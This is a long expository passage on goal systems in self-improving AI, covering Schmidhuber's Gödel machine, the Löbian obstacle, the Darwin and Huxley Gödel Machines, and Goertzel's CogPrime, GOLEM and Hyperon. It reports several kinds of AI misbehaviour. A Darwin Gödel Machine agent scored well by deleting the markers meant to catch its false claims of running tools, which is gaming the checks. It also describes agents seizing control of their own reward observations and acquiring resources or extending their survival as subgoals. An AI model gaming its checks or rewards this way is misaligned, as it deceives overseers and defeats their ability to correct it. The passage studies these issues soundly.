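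The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. A technique can extend its proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot add an invalid step. It can also read part of the machine's memory and enter the result as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. The searcher works in rounds and gives shorter techniques more time. In round i, a technique with prior probability P runs for 2^i × P steps, so one with probability 1/8 runs for one step in round 3 and 128 in round 10. The search therefore takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best technique would need alone. The constant is 1/P, which for a technique 100 bits long would again be about 10^30.

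While it builds a proof, a technique also writes a candidate rewrite, a program Schmidhuber calls the switchprog, which can replace any of the machine's software when it runs. When the last line of the proof has the required form, a checking routine confirms that the time step specified in the theorem has not passed. It then changes a bit called the switchbit from 0 to 1 and hands control to the switchprog, which is the only way the machine can start a rewrite.

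### What the machine has to prove

Schmidhuber's typical utility function is

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the complete state of the machine's memory at step t and Env is the state of its surroundings. This is the expected total of future rewards that he also used for the robot in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, but here the expectation depends on the whole state of the machine, including its program. Two programs in the same surroundings can therefore have different utilities, and the machine can compare them.

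The line that a proof must end with, the target theorem, makes that comparison:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ].

The target theorem is that, at step t₁, the machine can expect more reward if it runs the candidate than if it doesn't. The proof need not calculate either expected reward. If a candidate makes one subroutine of the searcher twice as fast and takes a moment to install, it may be easy to show that running it gives the larger expected reward without knowing how large that reward is. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't lower its expected reward.

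The formula for u is only one option. A user could instead ask for the best worst-case outcome, or for the most reward per unit of time. The journal version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), describes the utility function simply as "user-defined".

### A worked example

For example, a machine that runs for 1,000,000 steps and whose problem solver earns one reward every 10 steps will collect 100,000 rewards if it never rewrites itself. At the start, its searcher finds a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and that then yields one reward every 5 steps. The remaining 999,000 steps would bring in 199,800 rewards. If the axioms are strong enough to prove that the second total is larger, the machine switches.

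The same candidate rewrite gains less utility when fewer steps remain. With R steps left, keeping the current program yields R/10 and switching yields (R − 1,000)/5, so switching is better only when more than 2,000 steps remain.

However, a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching. Suppose that after another 50,000 steps it would find a second candidate that also takes 1,000 steps to install but triples the original rate. Waiting for that one earns 5,000 during the search and 284,700 afterwards. Whether the first candidate is still worth installing depends on what it does to the proof searcher.

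| Course of action | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite anything | 100,000 |
| Install the first candidate, which erases the proof searcher | 199,800 |
| Wait and install only the second candidate | 289,700 |
| Install the first candidate, which keeps the searcher, then the second | 294,400 |

If the first candidate erases the searcher, the target theorem is false, even though the candidate would double the machine's income. If the candidate leaves the searcher running, the theorem is true and the machine should switch to it at once.

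### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result generalises this. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, every rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal". By this he means that running the candidate now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The short proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, running the candidate or continuing to search. The utility of continuing already accounts for every candidate, possibly infinitely many, that the searcher might find later. If one of those made waiting better, switching would not have the higher utility, and consistent axioms would not have yielded the target theorem. The machine therefore cannot get stuck by taking a small gain that rules out a larger one, as it would have by erasing its searcher in the example.

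Schmidhuber concluded that later rewrites need no safeguard of their own. He argued that a second or third self-change would not be destructive because the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful, taking into account all the later changes that follow from it. He repeated the point in *Gödel Machine*, a lecture published by the science site Serious Science, where he also presented the machine as a way to formalise I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion.

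The rewrite is "optimal" only in a limited sense. The theorem compares switching now with waiting, for one particular searcher and one set of axioms. It does not compare the candidate with the best program that could exist, which the searcher may never write. It also does not guarantee that any rewrite will happen. If a machine has a hopeless problem solver and no provable improvement, it will run that solver until step T.

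The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the proof also needs them to be true. If the environment axioms state that pulling a lever brings a reward, and in reality it brings nothing, the machine can correctly derive that it should keep pulling the lever. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the designers describe the world, and an accurate description would be very hard to write for a robot in a kitchen or a city.

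### When a rewrite would change the goal

The utility function is part of the software, so a rewrite can replace it. In his list of possible self-improvements, Schmidhuber wrote that the machine might change its utility function and even its target theorem, but only if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. People often asked him whether the machine could adopt a "bogus" utility function that would give it huge rewards. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the change was useful by its present function.

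Suppose the machine from the example considers a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and brings in a new utility function that awards a point for every step, whatever happens. The new function would value the rest of the machine's life at 999,000. But the machine judges the rewrite by its present function, which counts only rewards that actually arrive. After the rewrite, the machine would have no reason to earn any, so the present function values the change at about 0, against 100,000 if the machine keeps its current goal. The machine therefore can't prove a gain and leaves its goal alone.

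Suppose a candidate's new utility function counts lever pulls. Pulling the lever happens to bring the rewards, and counting pulls is so much simpler than estimating future reward that the machine can collect a reward every 8 steps instead of every 10. Under the present function this scores 999,000 / 8 = 124,875, so the machine adopts the new function. If the axioms implied that the lever would stop working after step 500,000, the score would be 499,000 / 8 = 62,375, and the machine would keep the old one. The machine will replace its utility function whenever the change, with all its later consequences, produces more of what the old function counts.

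Omohundro later argued that AI systems of almost any design would protect their goals in this way, but the Gödel machine does so because its designer specified that the current utility function scores every change.

The rule protects the utility function as written, which may differ from what its author intended. Schmidhuber's typical function is a sum of reward signals. In his example of a reward axiom, only outside input can change the bits that carry the reward, so the machine can't set its own reward directly, but it can still arrange its surroundings so that the right input arrives. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that does very well at Hutter's version of the problem would probably find clever ways to seize control of its observations instead of bringing about what the reward was supposed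 to stand for. Schmidhuber himself described a mild version of this. In certain "uninteresting environments", where the most rewarding course is to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software, and by the theorem this rewrite is optimal.

The paper also presents some of Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals as attractive features. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. Even if it earned no reward while building, its total reward would increase if the new hardware raised its rate of reward by a little over 11%. Schmidhuber also imagined a robot that earns rewards in proportion to how long it survives, and noted that the formula takes account of the chance to extend the machine's life.

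The Gödel machine resembles a pure utility maximiser in that its goal is explicit and it ranks all outcomes by a single number, but it doesn't always take the action that ranks highest. Its problem solver acts by whatever methods it started with, and the utility function affects its behaviour only when the machine completes a proof that a rewrite would increase utility. Until then, it may behave like Yudkowsky's blob.

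The gap narrows if the rewrites are small enough. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan its route in detail, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now, so it makes one small change to its program and sets off. An agent that could do this for every decision would be choosing its actions by utility. How close a real machine could come depends on how much it can prove.

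### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore skip any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber acknowledged that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it would never prove a single target theorem. Rice's theorem also shows that no general procedure can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. On an extreme reading, only trivial improvements would be provable.

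Schmidhuber thought this reading was of little practical interest, because Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of programs and a machine with a limited life meets a limited number of events. Some useful proofs are short. He describes a machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) in a place where pressing a lever brings rewards. AIXI(t,l) gets no reward during its enormous set-up phase, and a few simple axioms are enough to prove that the machine should break off the set-up and press the lever. Nobody knows in advance what can be proved in the cases between the easy and the impossible.

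His other defence was that if a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is doubtful, because programmers seldom prove that a new version is better. They try it, keep it if it does well, and accept that it may fail later. Schmidhuber had used that principle in the 1990s in a learning method called the success-story algorithm. It let a program modify itself, checked from time to time whether rewards had been coming in faster since each modification, and undid those that had not paid off. This method could run on the computers of its day, but he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, since the older method could only measure past results.

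### Accepting a successor that reasons the same way

It is much harder for a machine to approve a rewrite that produces a program that will itself keep finding proofs and making rewrites than to approve one that speeds up a single routine. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses a simplified agent very close to the Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes another action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default. An outside observer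 can see that this agent will never do worse than its default, as long as whatever its logic proves is true.

Suppose the suggested action is to replace the agent with a successor built on the same plan. To prove that this is safe, the agent has to go through the onlooker's argument itself, and that argument relied on the successor's theorems being true. The successor uses the same logic, T. So the agent needs T to contain a general principle that holds for every statement φ:

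if T proves φ, then φ is true.

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, then T is inconsistent. When φ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1, this principle amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows more specifically that whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for a particular φ, it also proves φ. An agent with the general principle could therefore prove anything, including that its own default is the worst action available. An agent without the principle can't approve even an obviously safe successor.

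The machine also cannot check its successor's decisions one by one in advance. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a machine able to do this would already know everything its successor would do, so the successor would not be any smarter.

The trouble also arises outside formal logic, in a puzzle that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed. Either way the goal is met, so it doesn't press now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. An agent that reasons in standard set theory can't rely on its later self's arguments, so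 it presses the button straight away. The obstacle therefore also protects the agent from the paradox, and any way of removing it must avoid bringing the paradox back.

Schmidhuber's claim that the first proof covers every later rewrite is correct, but it applies only once the machine has such a proof. If a candidate changes the proof searcher even slightly, the machine would naturally try to show that the new searcher will make only useful rewrites, and for that it has to show that what the new searcher proves is true. The other side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, is no easier to evaluate, because a machine that doesn't switch will also go on rewriting itself by proof. Fallenstein and Soares remark of their own agent that when the default action depends on future proofs, the target theorem is very difficult to prove. The optimality theorem could therefore be true and still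 not apply to the rewrites that matter most, because the machine would never make them.

One partial workaround, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, is to build a ladder of logics. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ adds the principle that T₀'s theorems are true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can accept a successor that reasons in T₆, which can accept one in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀, and the rewriting has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite sequence of logics, each of which lets the agent trust the next, so that the rewriting never has to end. However, this trust covers only statements that some checkable condition holds at every time, such as the AI not having destroyed the world by then. They showed that the target theorem can take this form if the agent discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite.

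Another way is to give up certainty. Schmidhuber had noted that real hardware makes errors, so a practical Gödel machine would have to work with statements that are only probably true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The proofs also assume that success depends only on what an agent does and not on how its code is written, since otherwise an agent could do worse just by keeping its current code.

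Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. They call this result unsatisfying because the agent has no later self to trust. For an agent that decides case by case, they must also assume that its separate decisions fit together, and they admit that it then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. Using probability has not removed the older problems either. According to Fallenstein and Soares, one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle was subject to the procrastination paradox instead.

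### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which theorems the designers should add to the axioms so that the searcher wouldn't have to prove everything from scratch. In 2012, nine years after the first version, his group was still writing about what an implementation would need. Later programs inspired by the Gödel machine did run, but without the proofs. In *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, a language model rewrites the agent's own code without following a predefined routine.

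The best known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and colleagues presented in 2025. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent reviews records of its failures and proposes a change to its own code. The new agent then takes a benchmark test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent, because a poor agent sometimes has good descendants. Only the tools and instructions around the language model change. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

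A test score is much easier to get than a proof, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. The archive partly compensates by letting the system return to an older agent after a bad change. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop an agent from claiming to have run tools that it had not run. One descendant scored well by removing the markers that their program used to detect the false claims.

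The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from later in 2025 that Schmidhuber helped design, rates an agent by how well its descendants do rather than by its own score. This restores the original requirement that a rewrite be judged together with all the rewrites that follow it, but with an estimate instead of a proof. Goertzel's GOLEM had also replaced proof with estimates some years earlier.

These systems also differ from Schmidhuber's design in where they keep the standard for judging rewrites, which matters for the argument about goals. A Gödel machine's utility function is part of the program and decides which rewrites go through, so the program protects it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead judges its agents by a test and a selection procedure that they cannot rewrite. An agent in the archive has no stored utility function to preserve, and it survives if it passes the test, regardless of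 what, if anything, it is trying to do.

*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of the field, lists rewriting their own "agent scaffolding" among the things that language models now routinely do. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a return to proofs, with one required for every change a system makes to itself. She thinks progress in program verification and language models has made the idea worth revisiting. Her proofs would show that the system keeps some stated property, which is a more modest aim than showing that the change is the best one available.

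### Schmidhuber on provably friendly AI

Schmidhuber did not expect the Gödel machine to help make AI safe, though its design seemed to suit the Singularity Institute's needs. The machine keeps its goal and changes itself only after a proof, so it should stay friendly if given a friendly utility function. He gave his reasons in *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), a reply in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* to the philosopher David Chalmers's essay on the singularity, where he wrote, "All attempts at making sure there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed."

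Schmidhuber did not dispute that one machine could keep a friendly goal. He argued that once somebody published a workable design for a self-improving AI that accepted any utility function, many users would give it many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. The AIs would then compete. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which utility functions helped the AIs that had them to multiply, and the survivors would define what counted as moral.

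The argument allows for a friendly Gödel machine but predicts that it would have rivals. This prediction depends on somebody publishing the recipe. A cautious group could keep it secret, but would also have to stop others from stealing the design or finding it independently. The prediction also depends on no machine getting so far ahead that it could prevent the rest from being a threat. Yudkowsky, who expected a hard takeoff, thought that one machine would, so he put all his effort into the first machine.

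## Novamente and OpenCog: several top-level goals competing for attention

The Gödel machine has one utility function, which affects its behaviour only when the machine completes a proof. Ben Goertzel's designs give a machine several top-level goals at once. These goals influence its processing from moment to moment, because a goal with more of the machine's attention gets more computing time. Goertzel began this work with Novamente and continued it in CogPrime, a design for human-level AGI that his group set out to build with the OpenCog software. The book *Engineering General Intelligence* describes CogPrime in more than 1,000 pages, and *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) gives a shorter account.

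### One network for beliefs and goals

CogPrime keeps most of its knowledge in a single network, the AtomSpace. Its nodes stand for objects, ideas, words and procedures, and its links record how these are related. Both nodes and links are called Atoms. One group of Atoms might record that cats eat mice, and another, in Ben Goertzel's own example, that he is incompetent in the context of golf. Most Atoms have no English name, and a node gets its meaning from its links to other Atoms.

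Every Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value consists of a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a weight of evidence. If a dog got food 4 of the 5 times it begged, the strength would be 80%, the same as if it got food 400 times out of 500, but the second case would have far more evidence for it. The attention value consists of short-term importance, which governs how much processor time the Atom gets, and long-term importance, which governs whether it stays in memory.

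Goals are also Atoms. Goertzel chose this over a separate goal module so that the methods that reason about facts and distribute attention would also work on goals. The goals are explicit, like the entry "73 degrees by seven" in the heating controller, but they are stored in the same network that the system keeps altering as it learns.

### Rules that connect a situation, a procedure and a goal

The system acts on its goals through rules of the form

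Context ∧ Procedure → Goal,

where ∧ means "and". Such a rule states that if the context seems to hold now and the system carries out the procedure, it can expect to achieve the goal with a certain probability. Goertzel's examples come from a virtual dog. In the context of a ball lying nearby and the owner saying "fetch", a certain routine will please the owner.

When part of a rule is missing, the system tries to fill it in. If it has the context and the goal, a program called MOSES looks for a procedure by generating many small programs, keeping the more successful ones and varying them. If it has a procedure that has worked before, such as begging, a reasoning component called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) looks for another context where the procedure should work, probably one with a friendly person. PLN also creates subgoals. A dog trying to find food may adopt the subgoal of following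 other dogs, because it has observed that they are often on their way to food.

PLN also estimates the probabilities. To estimate whether asking Bob for food will work, it uses what happened when this dog or others asked him before. If the dog has never asked Jim, but Jim resembles Bob in many ways and Bob usually says yes, PLN raises its estimate for Jim.

### Paying for processor time

A network of this kind soon contains far more rules than a computer can consider at once. CogPrime handles this with an artificial economy whose currency is short-term importance. *Economic Attention Allocation*, by a developer with the user name ferrouswheel in the OpenCog project's records, describes Atoms and processes earning wages when the system uses them in work that leads to its goals, and paying rent for the resources they take up. The total stays constant, so one Atom can gain importance only if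 others lose it. Atoms also pass some of their importance along links to other Atoms that have tended to be important at the same time. The Atoms with the most short-term importance make up the system's working memory. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), all the cognitive processes use short-term importance to choose which Atoms to work on.

Spending on goals starts with the pre-programmed top-level goals, which Goertzel calls "ubergoals". Each has a budget of currency, which it passes to subgoals and procedures through "requests for service", in effect offers to pay for work that serves the goal.

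He illustrated this with a thought experiment about a finished CogPrime robot whose teacher asks it to build something she hasn't seen before out of blocks. The goal of pleasing the teacher gets a large budget, because there is a fairly clear way to achieve it, while the goal of gaining knowledge gets less. Currency flows to the subgoal of building a new structure, and from there to a process that blends existing concepts, because new concepts have surprised people in the past. The process produces "car-man", and the robot builds a car with a torso, arms and a head. Atoms connected with its failed attempts lose short-term importance but may keep enough long-term importance for the robot to recall them later. When the teacher calls the result beautiful, the Atoms and processes that contributed to it gain importance.

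In *Creating Friendly AI*, a subgoal loses its value as soon as the AI stops predicting that it serves the top-level goal. CogPrime instead stores a subgoal's estimated usefulness and its share of attention as separate numbers, so a subgoal could keep getting processor time for a while after the reason for it had disappeared.

### Demands and moods

Budgets for the top-level goals need to depend on the machine's condition, so that a robot with a low battery doesn't keep playing with blocks. *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller, 2011) drew on the Psi theory of Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg. The theory explains human action through a small set of physiological, social and cognitive drives, such as the needs for food, company and certainty about one's surroundings. Each drive is a demand with a level that changes over time. When the level moves away from its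 target, an urge arises and grows with the gap.

Dörner's theory also has modulators, which work somewhat like moods. They affect how the system pursues all its goals rather than directing it to a particular one. They set how aroused it is, how much detail it takes in, and how readily it drops one goal for another. A later paper by Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, also titled *OpenPsi*, formalised part of the theory and borrowed technical ideas from MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's implementation of the theory.

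Experience determines an agent's goals to a greater extent in MicroPsi than in CogPrime. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a MicroPsi agent begins with urges and learns its goals, which are the situations and actions that have satisfied or frustrated those urges. In CogPrime, the programmers write the top-level goals, and experience mainly produces subgoals.

### One decision by a virtual dog

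Goertzel suggested three top-level goals for a robot in a preschool: pleasing the teacher, learning new information and skills, and protecting its body. A virtual dog could have the same goals, with its owner, Bob, in place of the teacher. Suppose the dog has 100 units of currency to divide among its goals and knows one suitable procedure for each. A simple way to choose a procedure is to multiply each goal's budget by the estimated chance that its procedure will succeed, then run the one with the highest result. The 100 units are only illustrative, and the real design has many more steps.

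| Situation | Fetch the ball, to please Bob (80% chance) | Beg, to look after the body (50% chance) | Explore the shed, to learn something (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob says "fetch" | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 | 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 |
| An hour later, energy is low | 25 × 0.8 = 20 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 |
| Bob says "fetch", but the shed door creaks | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | 22 × 0.5 = 11 | 48 × 0.9 = 43.2 |

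When Bob says "fetch", the dog fetches the ball. An hour later its energy has dropped below the target, the urge for food has raised the budget for its body, and it begs. In the last row, the dog hears a creak that resembles a sound that came before an earlier discovery, so importance spreads from the memory of that sound to the goal of learning. The dog ignores Bob and goes to the shed, although its energy, its chances of success and the likely results are the same as in the first row.

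A modulator such as excitement can change the outcome again. Suppose the dog switches to another goal only if that goal scores higher than the current one by some margin. After an hour of fetching, begging scores 50% higher than fetching, so a dog with a margin of 20% switches to begging. If excitement has raised the margin to 60%, the dog keeps fetching.

### Whether CogPrime maximises anything

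In each row the dog chooses the procedure with the highest score, so in a narrow sense it is always maximising something. A fixed utility function could explain the first two rows by giving food a higher value when the dog is low on energy. The last row is harder to explain this way, because the outcomes are the same and only the system's attention has shifted. As with the heating controller, a single ranking would fit only if an observer counted a trip to the shed after a creak as a different outcome from the same trip without one.

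CogPrime thus has explicit goals without a fixed ranking of all outcomes. Demands with a target range also give it less to maximise, because once the dog's energy is back in range the urge disappears and the goal loses most of its budget. (An expected-utility maximiser with the same target would go on hoarding food to make success a little more certain.)

Some parts of the design do maximise. MOSES searches for programs that score well on a given test, and when the system fills in a rule it looks for the version with the highest probability. Goertzel also defines goal-oriented behaviour as interaction that "appears like an attempt to maximize some reasonably simple function". His definition describes a system from the outside, as do the definitions of intelligence as maximisation.

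*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a review of the field, nevertheless reads CogPrime as a maximiser. It concludes that CogPrime "roughly replicates the functionality of AIXI", with PLN in place of AIXI's uncomputable method of prediction. The comparison rests on both systems first identifying their situation and then choosing an action for long-term benefit, but most planning systems do that. AIXI adds up a single stream of rewards, and CogPrime's attention economy has no equivalent.

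### Activity that serves no particular goal

Goertzel expected much of what a CogPrime system did to arise without any explicit goal. He described a mind as driven by both the pursuit of goals and self-organisation, in which existing patterns give rise to new ones whether or not anything requires them. The two help each other. An agent builds a surprising structure more easily if it has already spent hours playing with blocks for no reason, and a request for something surprising may lead it to patterns that turn up in its later play. His main claim about AGI was therefore that it needs to spend "much of its resources" on its goals, leaving the rest for other activity.

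This is in tension with Goertzel's expectation that a typical CogPrime system would have much more consistent and less conflicted motivations than any human, because it would explicitly choose the actions that seemed most likely to achieve its goals. He gave this as a reason to expect it to behave more ethically than people. But the argument covers only the goal-driven part of the system. Spontaneous processes also determine which memories are active and which ideas are available, and the same attention economy that diverts a dog to a shed could distract a robot from keeping a promise. Goertzel acknowledged that his group had no system advanced enough for experiments on its ethics.

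### Whether the top-level goals can change

In ordinary operation, the programmers' top-level goals stay in place. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on the successor to the original software, describes a process that creates, merges and removes subgoals based on the "given top-level goals".

Their effect can still change a great deal. A goal with almost no currency has little influence, even though it remains in memory. A goal's meaning can also shift, because it depends on links that the system keeps revising. If the dog first learns that Bob is pleased when he smiles, and later finds that Bob also smiles when he is embarrassed, the goal of pleasing Bob will lead the dog to act differently, even though no one has edited the goal.

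Goertzel thought some of this was desirable. In 2006 he had described a Friendly AI as one that would promote people's joy and growth while respecting their freedom to choose. Values this broad need interpretation, and he expected an AGI raised by compassionate people in something like a school to arrive at its own variant of common-sense human ethics, which would keep developing along with ours. He even considered giving an AGI the top-level goal of achieving some good outcome, improving this goal in the spirit of the original, and then pursuing the improved version.

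Self-modification made this riskier, since a series of small rewrites might carry the system away from anything its designers had intended. Goertzel called this goal drift. When he wrote a paper on it in 2008, he warned readers of his blog not to let the equations mislead them. He said the paper contained "speculative ideas without any real proof" (Goertzel 2008).

### GOLEM: keeping the goal while replacing the program

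His most definite answer to goal drift was the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents it as a framework that designers could wrap around many different AGI systems. The framework has five main parts:

- an operating program, which controls the machine's behaviour at present;
- a goal evaluator, which scores possible future states of the world by how well they meet the goal;
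- a record of what the machine has observed and done;
- a predictor, which uses that record to estimate what would happen if a given program were in control;
- a searcher, which looks for better programs.

The predictor could be a powerful special-purpose AI with no general intelligence. In symbols, GOLEM looks for the program π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(w | π, h) × G(w), summed over all possible futures w,

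where h is the record so far and G(w) is the score that the goal evaluator gives to future w. If a candidate program has a higher value than the current one, it takes over. The candidate can be very different from its predecessor, which is how the design allows for radical self-improvement. GOLEM makes the same kind of comparison as the Gödel machine, but with an estimate where Schmidhuber required a proof.

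As in the Gödel machine, the goal survives because the machine uses its existing goal to decide whether to accept a replacement. Goertzel wanted a machine that would either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting.

For GOLEM to preserve its goals, the goal evaluator and the rule for replacing programs must stay unchanged, or the machine could lower its own standards. The predictor must also be good enough to foresee the behaviour of programs that may be cleverer than any in its record. Small errors add up over many replacements. If each replacement carried a 0.1% chance that the predictor had missed a fatal change of goal, the chance of 1,000 safe replacements would be about 37%. Goertzel's argument that GOLEM could preserve its goals is informal, and he claimed only that it "may be capable" of doing so.

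GOLEM is much closer than CogPrime to the utility-maximiser assumption. It has a fixed function G for ranking futures and puts the program with the highest expected score in control. But Goertzel never proposed to build it. In a 2010 essay republished by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he called it a possible path to provably safe AGI but "too computationally wasteful to be practically feasible". The searcher has to compare whole programs, and the predictor has to work out how each one would affect the world. A program with just 50 independent yes-or-no design choices has about 10^15 versions. Checking them all at a million a second would take about 36 years, and real AGI software would have far more choices. A more efficient searcher could skip most versions, but it would still need a reliable forecast for every serious candidate.

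This led Goertzel to suspect that any system with a high level of general intelligence and realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. The idea became part of his case against SIAI's demand for provable safety. GOLEM still appears in his 2021 survey, *The General Theory of General Intelligence*.

### What ran, and what his group tested

Companies applied parts of OpenCog to language processing, financial prediction and genetics, and one project combined its reasoning and language components to generate biological hypotheses from medical abstracts. These uses relied on individual components, so they provide little evidence about the goal system.

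In 2007 and 2008 Goertzel's group ran virtual dogs on a variant of OpenCog called the OpenPetBrain. The dogs learned new behaviours from imitation and reinforcement, responded to commands and questions in English, and explored their world spontaneously. Goertzel wrote that their intelligence was not closely comparable to that of real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 the group also used OpenCog to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot, but connected OpenCog to the robot's perception and movement software in an "extremely simplistic" way.

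The OpenCog records list the attention economy as implemented, and OpenPsi was also run. *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* (2012) reports simulations in which the model's emotional changes showed hints of distinct phases, with a trigger, a period of self-amplification and a return to stability. Cai and his colleagues used the model to control a virtual robot in a game, and IndiaAI's *Probing the principles of Psi theory and AI* mentions interfaces to Hanson Robotics robots.

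The complete system remained a plan. In 2012 Goertzel wrote that his group had tested the combination of PLN and the attention economy for handling goals "only in fairly simple cases in the virtual world". The robot that builds a car-man was imaginary. He added that testing components separately reveals little about CogPrime as a design for a mind, and that meaningful tests of the whole would have to wait until nearly all of it existed. This is reasonable for a design whose parts depend on one another, but it also means that failures in small tests could never be strong evidence against it.

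### Goals in OpenCog Hyperon

Hyperon is the rebuilt version of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* calls CogPrime the framework's historical default model of the mind, so top-level goals, subgoals and the attention economy carry over. Developers can still use the software for other designs.

The newer work focuses on what happens to goals when the system changes itself. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, starts from the conflict between improving in ways that earlier versions could not have foreseen and keeping certain things constant. A metagoal is a goal about how the other goals may change. One kind requires every self-modification to bring the system closer to its intended goals. If each change left at most 90% of the remaining distance, ten changes would leave at most about 35% of the original distance. A weaker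 kind lets the goals evolve, but at a controlled rate.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) extends OpenPsi to agents that talk with people. It keeps the agent's motivational state in a structure that people can inspect, not just in what the agent writes about itself. The agent scores its options with a fast method that responds mainly to the most urgent need and a slow one that weighs several goals. Urgency and arousal determine how much each method counts.

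Suppose a student asks a tutoring agent for help. The fast method gives a direct answer 10 points and a full explanation 2, while the slow method gives the direct answer 6 and the explanation 7. If the exam starts in ten minutes and the fast method counts for 90%, the direct answer scores 9.6 to the explanation's 2.5. On a quiet evening, when the fast method counts for only 10%, the explanation scores 6.5 to the direct answer's 6.4.

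Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes OmegaClaw, an agent that can modify itself, as the first Hyperon program that an ordinary person can easily chat with. In mid-2026 he had a small group of these agents running from a laptop, working on how they focus on their goals and update the goals' details.

This led him to ask what it means for a system to have a goal. *Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) distinguishes stored, stable and possessed goals. A stored goal is a sentence somewhere in memory, and a stable goal is one that the system's deliberate self-modifications don't erode. A system possesses a goal if its ordinary processes would rebuild the goal after somebody deleted the sentence, and the rebuilt goal would control its behaviour again. He gives human honesty as an example, since it lies in a person's habits, memories and relationships as much as in any stated principle.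 By this standard, the entry in the heating controller is only a stored goal.

In the design for Hyperon, each core value has its own region of the network, containing the memories it was learned from, its links to decisions and a set of repair rules. A measure of damage counts what is missing or disconnected. To preserve the value, repair must keep up with damage. Suppose each round of self-modification and ordinary wear adds 3 points of damage. If repair removes half of the total after every round, the damage never rises above 6. If repair removes 2 points a round, the damage grows by 1 a round, and a value that fails at 20 points is lost after about 20 rounds, although no single round looks dangerous.

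In the attention economy, repair has to compete for currency with everything else the system is doing. An attacker could therefore destroy a value without altering it directly, by making sure that repair gets too little attention. Goertzel's remedy is to guarantee repair a minimum of resources from outside the economy.

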